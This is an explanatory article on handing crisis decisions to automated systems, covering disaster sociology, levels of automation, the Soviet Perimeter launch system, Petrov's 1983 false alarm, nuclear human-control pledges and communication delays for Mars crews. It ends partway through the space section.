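# Delegating Coordination and Decisions to AI Systems in a Crisis

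## What a crisis does to institutions, and what it means to delegate a decision

Delegating decisions to machines in a crisis means giving an automated system choices that officials, commanders or managers would normally make, because those people have too little time, staff or information, or cannot reach one another. The practice is older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). Stock exchanges use a fixed formula to halt trading when prices fall far enough, and some air-defence batteries can fire at an incoming missile without a new order. Newer systems learn patterns from data, and governments and aid agencies use them to estimate damage from satellite pictures or to choose households for relief. Most research on the subject comes from sociologists and political scientists, who since the late 1940s have studied how disasters affect people and organisations, and from engineers and psychologists,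 who have studied how working alongside automation affects people.

### Crisis, isolation and coordination

Under the standard definition, set out in *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007), policymakers face a crisis when something seriously threatens the basic structures or values of a system and they must make vital decisions quickly, without knowing enough. Climate change and future pension deficits are serious threats, but they rarely produce a widespread sense of crisis because they set no immediate deadline. Perception also matters. A flood that kills 200 people is more or less routine in Bangladesh but would be a major crisis in Miami or Paris.

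Isolation is the loss or long delay of contact between those who must act and those who normally authorise or advise them. A submarine out of radio range is isolated. A spacecraft crew whose questions take twenty minutes to reach Earth is also isolated, even though the link works, because advice that arrives after a decision is due cannot inform it.

A coordination function is a task that aligns many people's actions, such as allocating aid, ordering an evacuation or assigning targets. Neighbours can dig one another out of rubble, but they cannot warn a whole region or decide which district gets the pumps. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, a founder of the Disaster Research Center in the United States, summarised some forty years of fieldwork in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993). It describes issuing warnings, setting community priorities, receiving outside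 help and dividing work among agencies as tasks that only organisations can perform. These are also the tasks that people most often propose to automate.

### Four pressures on human decisions

A shortage of time changes how people decide. Boin and 't Hart report that well-trained operators in an emergency match the situation to a mental picture of an earlier one and make the decision that goes with it, rather than weighing options one by one. This is fast and often works well, but it fails when the picture is wrong. In the control room of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators misread a warning signal, applied the correct response for a different problem, and made matters worse by repeating it.

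Too much information can do as much harm as too little. After any large event, officials have to work out what is happening and what will happen next from a mass of reports, rumours and images. Quarantelli attributed much of the difficulty to messages not reaching the right people. For example, news may reach the head nurse of a hospital's emergency room but never the administrator who needs it. The volume of information has grown since he wrote. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports that drones, satellites and social media now inundate decision-makers with data, and gives this as a reason to let software sort it. Sorting solves only part of the problem, though, because the results still have to reach the person who needs them.

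Lost contact is rarer than after-action reports suggest. Quarantelli found that only the most unusual or catastrophic disasters knock out most means of communication, and that amateur radio operators and runners on foot soon fill the gaps. He was writing in 1993, before emergency services relied on mobile networks and the internet, so this finding may no longer hold. He also found that when senior officials are out of reach, middle- and even lower-ranking staff make decisions they normally wouldn't. Losing contact with headquarters therefore does not by itself create a need for an AI system to decide. The need is strongest where nobody on the spot has the authority or knowledge to decide and no messenger can get through.

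Crises also leave institutions short of staff and of procedures that fit. Key officials tend to work around the clock until they collapse or their judgment fails, and their replacements start with incomplete information because people seldom write anything down at the height of an emergency. A major disaster may also require work that no local agency does in ordinary times, such as listing missing persons or handling hundreds of bodies. Quarantelli found only a partial correlation between preparing for disasters and managing them well. An automated system does not tire, and it can keep a log for the next shift. But when no procedure covers a task, usually nobody has written the rules or collected the training data that such a system would need.

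### Threat-rigidity and the pull towards the centre

The threat-rigidity thesis, which Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981, describes how organisations respond to these pressures. Amabile and Conti (1999) restate its definition of a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people foresee harm to their vital interests. Under threat, people attend to less information and get it through fewer channels, and fewer people at a higher level make more of the decisions. Together these effects push a person, group or organisation towards the response it has practised most. A flood agency under threat would hear from fewer of its field offices, send more approvals through its director, and carry out last year's plan.

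*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Psych Safety's summary of the 1981 paper, limits the thesis with two conditions that later writers often omit. Groups unite behind their leaders when they blame the threat on something external and expect to overcome it. When they blame their own failings or expect to lose, the thesis predicts that cohesion will fall and dissent will come into the open. Staw and his colleagues also did not think rigidity was always harmful. If a new flood resembles the last one, last year's plan may be exactly right. Rigidity is dangerous when past experience no longer applies to the threat.

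The evidence for the thesis is thinner than its popularity suggests. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton based their argument on earlier studies and collected no new data, and much of the material on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed later work in *Old Habits Die Hard* and concluded that researchers had cited the theory widely but done little to develop it, so the conditions under which it holds remain unclear. One experiment also complicates the idea that power moves to the leader. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports on 40 teams, each made up of a leader, an expert and a member without power. It suggests that teams were more likely to name the expert than the leader as most influential when the expert was competent, and the reverse when the expert was incompetent. Under threat, then, influence may concentrate in fewer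 people but still go to whoever seems knowledgeable. A software system that appears competent might conceivably gain that influence, although the experiment included only human experts.

Governments often write the same contraction of control into law. Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers (2024), in *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands*, discuss a "centralization reflex", the belief that concentrating power at the top improves the response to a crisis. After a fireworks factory exploded in Enschede in 2000 and a fire killed 14 young people in a Volendam bar some months later, the Dutch state took firefighting and emergency health services away from the municipalities and formed 25 safety regions. Under a 2010 act, the mayor of a region's largest city directs the response to a crisis. Boin and colleagues present this history as an interpretation and accept that they cannot prove that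 a stronger sense of crisis caused the stronger executive. They point out that the causation can also run the other way, because a government that wants more power has a reason to call its problems crises.

Emergency powers are the most extreme form of this. Most countries have laws that move crisis decisions to the national government and a few office holders. These laws may also restrict freedom of movement or suspend normal checks, for example by letting a minister act before parliament has voted. As a result, fewer people have to agree before an AI system goes into use, and fewer can stop it. There is a separate dispute about whether these powers end when the emergency does.

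Centralisation slows decisions, because each one has to wait for the attention of a few people. Milić, Bilić and Janeš report in *Artificial Intelligence or Human Decision-making* that over-centralised approvals held up field work after the 2011 earthquake in Van, in eastern Turkey, though they rely on earlier accounts and present no data of their own. To shorten the wait, leaders can pass authority down to people nearer the scene, which Boin and ‘t Hart say usually makes a response more resilient. Or they can automate the approvals, so that one centrally chosen rule applies everywhere at once. Automation will appeal to an organisation that wants to move faster without giving up control, but it loses the local knowledge that makes passing authority down work.

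### What people do when institutions fail

Disaster sociologists have looked for decades for the chaos that might be expected without a functioning centre, and have mostly failed to find it. Quarantelli drew on more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center and on other scholars' work in some three dozen countries. He concluded that people in disasters are frightened but very rarely panic, in the sense of fleeing wildly or breaking down. Many head towards the damage to help. Survivors begin searching before the impact is fully over, and their efforts typically account for over 90 percent of rescues. Crime almost always falls. Officials in key posts stay at work even when worried about their families.

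The contrary belief also has consequences. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, reporters described the survivors first in terms of civil unrest and then in terms of urban warfare. Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006) found in *Metaphors Matter* that this coverage greatly exaggerated the amount and severity of looting and reinforced calls for a larger military role in disaster management. Dcruz and colleagues point to an institutional failure in the same storm, in which federal, state and local authorities worked at cross purposes and aid and evacuation came late. Tierney's earlier chapter *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) counts as myths both the idea that the public will panic and the idea that disasters are best managed through hierarchies of command and control.

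In their work on threat-rigidity, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton expected decisions to move up the hierarchy, whereas Quarantelli reported that decentralised decision-making is common in disasters. Part of the disagreement may come from the different kinds of event they considered. Threat-rigidity research covers declining firms and governments in diplomatic confrontations, where the threat can last for months and leaders have time to take over decisions. Quarantelli mostly described towns in the hours and days after a flood or an explosion. His findings may not carry over to a war or a market crash, and he himself treated catastrophes that reach far beyond one community as a separate category. Still, his view has much more field evidence behind it for sudden civil disasters, and it is a poor default to assume that institutions will collapse and the public will then be helpless.

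Quarantelli did not claim that goodwill is enough. Volunteers can arrive in such numbers that they burden the staff who have to direct them. Police forces quarrel over who may set up a roadblock. Agencies that all favour coordination mean different things by it, and some mean only telling the others what they are about to do. Quarantelli thought that a commander could not settle this by decree: "Coordination cannot be imposed. It has to be created." This applies to software too. A program can compute an allocation of ambulances in seconds, but the ambulance services still have to accept it. Boin and ’t Hart doubt that any single crisis centre can run a response, however good its information technology.

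The sociology also changes what an automated system should be compared with when deciding whether to delegate to it. Without the system, someone would usually still act, such as a deputy who has taken over from her chief or a group of neighbours with a boat. A fair test would compare the system with them.

### Delegation as a scale

Delegating a decision means letting a system make it. An organisation can do this formally, by order or by law, or drift into it by routinely accepting what the system recommends. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A flood system might collect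 river readings and forecast the crest without human help, yet leave the evacuation order entirely to the mayor.

For the choice of action, they used a ten-step scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. A small change near the middle of the scale has large effects. At one step the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. The table groups the steps into the four arrangements that matter most in a crisis.

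| Arrangement | What the system does | What happens if the human stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommends or ranks options while a human formally decides | Nothing |
| Human in the loop | Prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it | Nothing |
| Human on the loop | Acts unless a supervising person stops it | The action goes ahead |
| Full automation | Acts with nobody placed to stop it | The action goes ahead |

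The last column matters because isolation and overload both produce silence. A supervisor who has lost the link, or who has forty alerts on the screen and time for five, cannot use a veto, so a system with a human on the loop becomes fully automated for most practical purposes. With a human in the loop, the same silence stops everything, which is safe if the danger comes from acting but ruinous if it comes from delay.

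One answer is pre-delegation, which means granting authority in advance, to take effect only if stated conditions are met. This lets people decide while they can still think and consult. But they have to describe the emergency before they have seen it, and the system will act on their description.

The scale describes designs better than it describes people at work. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with other specialists that models of this kind may not capture how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what happens in real control rooms. One source of this gap is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to flag. For example, a duty officer might approve a badly drawn evacuation zone, or never notice that the program left a village off the map. Dcruz and colleagues attribute the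 bias to the apparent objectivity of automated decisions, which makes users complacent. Researchers have tested it in staged evacuations and other settings.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, describes how the habit can become an institution when a human operator supervises a drone swarm over a disaster area. The operator's screen shows information that has already been filtered, scored and ranked. If the display puts certain alerts at the top, staff learn to work from the top down, trainers teach the habit, and in time it becomes standard procedure. The operator remains formally responsible but has lost any practical chance to interrupt or to read the situation differently. Decision support can thus become delegation without anyone having decided to delegate. Longo reasons from a wide review of the literature and did not observe crews over time, so the mechanism is plausible,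 but how often it occurs has not been measured.

### When delegation pays: an illustration

A simple rule shows the trade between speed and accuracy. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Delegate if

c(t_h − t_m) > L(e_m − e_h)

In this formula, c is the loss from each minute of delay, t is the time taken to decide, L is the loss from a wrong decision, and e is the error rate, with h for the human and m for the machine. The left side is the loss avoided because the machine decides faster, and the right side is the extra loss expected from its mistakes.

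Suppose an officer needs 10 minutes to decide which bridge to close in a flood and a program needs 1. Each minute of delay does 1 unit of harm, and closing the wrong bridge does 200. The officer is wrong 5 percent of the time and the program 8 percent. Delegating avoids 9 units of harm from delay and adds 200 × 0.03 = 6 units of expected harm from errors, so the program should decide. If the river then takes a course unlike anything in the program's data, and the program's error rate rises to 15 percent as a result, the added harm from errors is 200 × 0.10 = 20 units. That is more than the 9 units saved, so the officer should decide. The two choices do equal expected harm when the program's error rate is 9.5 percent.

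The decision to delegate therefore depends on a number that is hard to know during an emergency. Dcruz and colleagues report that their system was 38.93 percent more accurate than people with disaster experience. But the test was to classify posts and images from past disasters, and the people were victims, volunteers and other stakeholders, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a trained duty officer facing a new event. Dcruz and colleagues also note that models trained on a leading set of satellite images, mostly from the United States and the western Pacific, rarely transfer cleanly to places that the set under-represents, which is the 15 percent case.

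The officer's figures can change too. If exhaustion raises the officer's error rate from 5 to 12 percent, delegation is again the better choice, even with the program's error rate at 15 percent. Isolation can slow the officer down, and with error rates of 5 percent for the officer and 15 for the program, delegation is better once the officer takes longer than 21 minutes to answer. Automation bias makes using both worse than using either alone. If the officer spends 3 minutes approving whatever the program proposes, the total is 3 + 30 = 33 units, against 31 for the program alone and 20 for the officer working unaided.

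The rule leaves out at least three things. First, it treats each decision separately, but one program may make the same decision in a hundred places. If its errors are independent, an 8 percent error rate means that about eight bridges in a hundred will close wrongly. If they all come from a single shared fault, the same rate means an 8 percent chance that all hundred will close wrongly and a 92 percent chance that none will. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but no emergency service would treat them as equivalent.

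The formula also treats the harm from an error as fixed. If contact never returns, t_h grows without limit, and under the rule the machine should decide however often it is wrong. That may be tolerable for closing bridges, which someone can reopen, but not for launching a missile. The formula leaves out reversibility, the practical ability to undo a decision or to take back the authority to make it.

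It also has no term for legitimacy. Public bodies are meant to be fair and lawful as well as quick, and people ask who decided, by what right, and where they can object. A mayor who orders an evacuation can explain the order and lose an election over it. If residents stay in their houses because they won't take the same order from a program, the nine minutes it saved don't help them.

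## The Soviet Perimeter system: launch authority when leaders cannot be reached

The Soviet political leaders and the General Staff, the country's highest military body, had the authority to order nuclear retaliation. A surprise attack on Moscow could have killed them within minutes, or left them alive in a bunker with no working line to their missiles. Crews in distant silos might then have survived with their weapons intact but been unable to fire, because the General Staff held part of the unlock codes to stop lower ranks from launching on their own. An enemy who believed that a strike on the capital would prevent retaliation had a reason to attack first.

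The Soviet Union devised Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, in the 1970s to send a launch order to its surviving missiles if the people who would normally give that order could no longer be reached. It was an extreme case of pre-delegation, but it followed fixed rules and was not AI in the present sense. In the context of nuclear command, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses "AI" only for systems trained on large datasets.

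### From activation to launch

Bruce Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details for him. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes the following sequence.

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains the missing part of the unlock codes, and from then on the station can work on its own.
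2. Devices at the station watch for nuclear explosions in the vicinity.
3. Other devices register any break in communications with the General Staff.
4. If there are explosions and the General Staff is silent, the apparatus forms a launch order, complete with codes.
5. A buried low-frequency antenna transmits the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
6. The command rockets, which serve as flying radio transmitters, launch themselves and cross the missile fields. During a flight of about 30 minutes they signal the nuclear missiles to fire, bypassing the local crews.

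The Soviet military rehearsed the chain on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent the activation message, and the radio station passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan, and one of them launched toward a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart, which looked like an ordinary test.

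Blair calls the first message "fail deadly". Once Perimeter was active, a lost signal moved it closer to launch, whereas most safety devices stop a machine when a signal disappears. On the scale of automation, this put the General Staff on the loop. It could hold the system back by staying in contact, but that veto depended on the link that an attack would cut. Blair describes no way of recalling the order after the command rockets had launched.

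### Whether a person still had to decide

There is good evidence for the command rockets, the activation by senior officers and the 1984 test. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. The fourth step is disputed.

Blair wrote that the system needed only a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and was otherwise automatic. Later accounts give the people in the bunker a larger role. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, said that duty officers deep underground had to launch the command rockets themselves, and only if the leadership had activated the system, contact had been lost and the sensors had detected nuclear explosions. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) follows this version and adds that the Soviet leadership considered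 a fully automatic system and rejected it. The journalist Nicholas Thompson reached a similar conclusion in *Wired* the same year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) summarises his article and says that authority would have passed to a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button.

Hoffman and Thompson both drew on Yarynich, so these accounts are not independent. But they are later and more specific than Blair's, and they probably describe the system that went on duty. Blair's small team and Yarynich's officers may be the same people. An officer who must press a button is a human in the loop, but if his orders were to press it whenever three indicators lit up, and his training left no room for doubt, his part was close to a mechanical procedure. Interviews with a few former insiders can establish that the bunker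 had a crew. They are weaker evidence of how much discretion the crew had, and nobody has seen a crew face the choice in a war.

### The argument that Perimeter calmed crises

Yarynich defended the system as a restraint on his own side. If early-warning satellites report incoming missiles, the leaders have perhaps ten or fifteen minutes to respond, and the report may be wrong. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, but if they wait and the attack is real, they may die before they can order a reply. With Perimeter active, they can risk waiting because retaliation no longer depends on their survival.

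A simple model with invented numbers shows the effect. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, and r the probability that retaliation will still happen if the leaders wait. V is the value they place on being certain to strike back, and W is the loss from starting a war by mistake. They launch on the warning if

p(1 − r)V > (1 − p)W

Suppose they weigh V and W equally. If the chance of retaliating after a decapitating strike is only 10 percent, they launch when they think the warning is more than 53 percent likely to be true. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90 percent, they launch only when they are more than 91 percent sure. If they thought a false alarm was 70 percent likely to be true, they would therefore start a war without Perimeter but wait with it.

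The argument is sound but incomplete, because the formula leaves out the chance that Perimeter itself fires in error. Blair thought this risk was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis, which is when leaders would turn the system on.

Requiring both explosions and silence gives much less protection against a false alarm if a single accident can produce both. Suppose that during a crisis the sensors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading, and the link to the General Staff had a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If these failures were independent, they would coincide once in 100,000 crises. But a large conventional explosion or an accident with a Soviet warhead might trip the sensors and cut the cables together. If the link failed half the time that the sensors gave a false reading, the risk would be 1 in 2,000, fifty times higher.

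Silence is also hard to interpret. The General Staff might be dead, but it might also be moving to another bunker, or discussing a ceasefire with the enemy while its line to the radio station is down. Conventional weapons can cause the same silence. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Perimeter's sensors were meant to distinguish a conventional attack from a nuclear one, but Blair does not report that they could distinguish a single detonation from the start of an all-out strike.

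The Soviet military kept Perimeter secret even from its own civilian arms negotiators, although a threat to retaliate deters only an enemy who knows about it. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet negotiator at the time, told Thompson that he had never heard of the system. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took the title of its piece on Perimeter from *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, which jokes about a doomsday machine that nobody has announced.

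Secrecy weakens Yarynich's argument less, because only the Soviet leaders had to know about the system to feel able to wait. But secrecy created a different danger, because American planners who didn't know about Perimeter might have thought that cutting off Moscow early in a war would prevent a Soviet reply, when it would have met one of the conditions for launching everything.

There is no public record of a Soviet leader turning Perimeter on in a real crisis and then holding fire because of it. Nor did the system replace launch on warning, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia still kept thousands of strategic warheads ready for immediate launch. Even if Perimeter made leaders more patient, they did not trust it enough to give up the option of launching on warning.

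### Commanders in place of the machine

The United States faced the same problem and gave launch authority to military commanders. They could order nuclear retaliation if they lost communications with national authorities and there were signs of nuclear detonations on American soil, conditions much like Perimeter's. Blair describes this as an American version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people holding launch authority. Variants existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed in 1993 that they were still in force. Declassified records show that President Eisenhower approved advance instructions of this kind in the late 1950s. From 1961 to 1990, the Strategic Air Command also kept a general in the air at all times, aboard an aircraft known as Looking Glass, to take over if an attack destroyed its ground headquarters.

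Unlike Perimeter's sensors, a general in an aircraft can try another radio, ask a pilot what the horizon looks like, or decide that one explosion does not mean war. He can also wait, since most bombers and submarines that survive the first hour will still be available in the second. If the courts survived, they could question him afterwards.

The drawback is that several people hold the authority, and any of them could make a mistake. If ten commanders each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake in a crisis, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 1 in 100. Codes would not have prevented this. Blair wrote that the military in both countries held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, so the presidents' control depended on discipline and procedure. He wanted the United States to revoke pre-delegation and take all nuclear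 forces off alert, with the warheads stored apart from the missiles. That would remove much of the pressure to decide within minutes, which is the reason for having either arrangement.

### What Petrov's judgment adds

The best-known evidence for keeping a person in the decision chain comes from a different part of the Soviet system. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre south of Moscow for the early-warning satellites. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missiles.

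Petrov said he relied on knowledge that the warning system did not use. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. The small number of missiles was by itself strong evidence of a malfunction. Suppose he had thought a real attack and a malfunction equally likely, that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles, and that half of all malfunctions would show five. The chance of a real attack would then be about 2 percent. The software reported with high confidence that it had detected launches, but it could not take into account how unlikely an attack with so few missiles was.

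People often draw stronger conclusions from the Petrov case than it supports. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to pass on a warning, and the officers and politicians above him might have doubted it too. He later said that he had been far from certain, and that colleagues with a more purely military training might have reported an attack. Statistically, one success in one trial is compatible with a success rate as low as 5 percent, and this wasn't a random trial. People remember Petrov because he was right, and they would have judged an officer who dismissed a real attack by the same reasoning differently.

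His position also differed from that of a crew in Perimeter's bunker. Petrov could telephone his superiors and check the radar, and no bomb had gone off. The bunker crew would have had to decide after their superiors had stopped answering and their instruments showed nuclear explosions. A human step adds most when the person has an independent source of information, which is harder to get in isolation. An isolated person can still hesitate, and that has some value when the act cannot be undone.

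### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in *War on the Rocks*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between when an attack is detected and when it arrives, so that a president might have too little time to decide. They suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system to detect an attack, choose among responses fixed in advance, and direct the nuclear forces.

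Perimeter was designed to act after nuclear weapons had exploded and the leaders could not be reached. A system meant to save time would apparently have to act on a warning, while the president was alive and possibly reachable. This weakens the case for such a system, because it would lose the one advantage Yarynich claimed for Perimeter, that leaders could wait out a false alarm. It would also have been poorly suited to handling the alarm that Petrov faced.

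Luke O'Brien replied in the same publication a few weeks later that the United States should not build a dead hand. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and was enthusiastic about military AI in general, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. The proposal's premise is also doubtful, because missile submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack however fast it came, so the United States could still retaliate even if the president ran out of time to decide. It might lose contact with anyone entitled to give the order, but more robust communications and a clear line of succession address that problem directly.

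Such a system would also be hard to train. RSIS points out that there is little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, and that a model that does well in simulations may still struggle in real operations. An adversary could also tamper with the training data, and the damage might stay hidden until a crisis. Researchers have since had language models play the leader in simulated nuclear crises, but nobody can collect a representative sample of real nuclear attacks.

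### What governments have promised

No nuclear-armed state publicly proposes to let AI decide on a launch, and several have ruled it out. On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have described such control as their long-standing policy. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) notes both statements. It also demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use.

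The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Six of them voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The table lists the nuclear-armed states' votes and the reasons RSIS gives for them.

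| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states' reasons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states run and disclose theirs |
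| India | Abstained | None reported |

Four of these governments had already affirmed human control in the statements that the resolution cites, so the votes do not amount to a rejection of it. India followed in October 2026, when its delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. The nuclear powers declined to support a text, negotiated with everyone else, that asked them to explain how they put the principle into practice. The resolution is not legally binding, so they presumably objected to the expectations that it might create.

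None of these promises defines whether a decision made in advance counts as human control. General Staff officers made a human decision when they activated Perimeter. A government could build a modern version, have its president switch it on in a crisis, and claim to have kept the 2024 promise. The resolution comes closer to excluding this because it covers oversight of the whole command system and would apply to a rule-based machine like Perimeter. But it does not specify when the human must exercise control, or what should happen if that human cannot be reached.

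In November 2026 there was a chance to be more specific. The setting was unfavourable for arms control in general. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February without a successor. Still, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judged that agreement might be easier on AI in nuclear command than on other nuclear or AI questions. Before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, the *South China Morning Post* reportedly wrote that Washington, Moscow and Beijing had been sounding each other out for weeks about a joint statement limiting AI in nuclear command. That account comes second-hand from the Bulgarian site Pogled.info, whose article *САЩ, Русия и Китай подготвят съвместно ограничение за изкуствения интелект* added that nobody had officially confirmed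 a final text.

The three leaders did issue a joint "declaration towards peace" on 19 November. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, they repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The nuclear passages the paper quotes contain nothing on AI.

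Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a separate understanding, which is known mainly from the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account does not report an agreement on military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

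Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 affirmation, which dealt only with nuclear use, but it is much less firm. It is an oral account by one side's finance minister, and it does not define "involved" or "major". Even an officer who presses a button when three lights come on would count as involved. Trump also used the summit to reject any "globalist regulation" of AI, so a treaty defining these terms looks unlikely for now.

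More practical steps would address the conditions that make a dead hand attractive. The Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. It also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, China and Russia notify one another before missile launches, and that China set up a round-the-clock risk reduction centre like the American and Russian ones. On 11 September 2001 those two centres helped reassure the Kremlin that American forces had not gone on alert against Russia. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, but Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported during the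 Shenzhen summit that they had yet to settle the details.

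## Space crews cut off from mission control

A crew flying to Mars will lose quick contact with Earth on a schedule that engineers can work out years ahead, whereas a surprise attack might have cut the Soviet leaders off from their missiles at any moment. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, and Mars is between roughly 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. A message therefore takes about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, and the reply takes as long again. *Mars Communications Disruption and Delay* (Chappell, Chai and Rucker, 2023) explains that the delay on a given day depends on the spacecraft's route. When the Sun lies between the planets, it blocks the link altogether for nearly two weeks.

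Crews on the International Space Station can consult a physician almost instantly and return to Earth within hours, according to Jacobs in *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*. Controllers on the ground can also watch the crew's work and interrupt it. A delay of only seconds to a minute makes it harder for them to catch a fast-moving problem, according to *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*. With delays of up to 40 minutes, the crew has to make time-critical decisions without the controllers.

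Delay harms some tasks more than others. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing by novices*, Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had instructors remotely guide beginners through five stitches. A 4-second delay made the work slower but no worse, so a doctor on Earth could probably still talk an astronaut on the Moon through stitching a simple wound. In an experiment by Fischer and Mosier, summarised in a NASA review by Karasinski (2025), teams took longer to repair failed equipment when messages were delayed. But the teams with no delay may have been more prone to incorrect repairs, perhaps because waiting gave the delayed teams time to think.

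### A cardiac arrest twenty minutes from Earth

Suppose an astronaut's heart stops when the one-way delay is 20 minutes. A crewmate sends a message within a minute, and the doctors on Earth need five minutes to answer.

| Minutes after the collapse | On the spacecraft | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The crew start chest compressions | Monitors show the patient's heartbeat from 20 minutes earlier |
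| 1 | A crewmate reports the arrest | Nobody knows |
| 15 | A successful resuscitation has often ended by now | Nobody knows |
| 21 | The crew are still treating the patient, or have stopped | The report arrives |
| 26 | No advice yet | The doctors reply |
| 46 | The advice arrives | The doctors do not know whether the patient is alive |

The 15-minute figure comes from *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) during spaceflight*, a guideline from German and European societies of aerospace medicine. It advises crews on Mars missions to seek help from Earth during a resuscitation only if someone who isn't treating the patient is free to ask. They must still report the emergency, but they cannot use the report to ask for permission. Any authority to give a drug or stop compressions has to come from rules agreed before launch that delegate those decisions to people.

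A slower illness leaves time to consult a doctor on Earth, but the delay still makes it hard to question the patient. A doctor who suspects a kidney stone might need ten answers. If each question depends on the last answer, the interview takes ten round trips of 40 minutes, or almost seven hours. The doctor can send all ten questions together and wait 40 minutes, but then can't adapt them to what the patient says.

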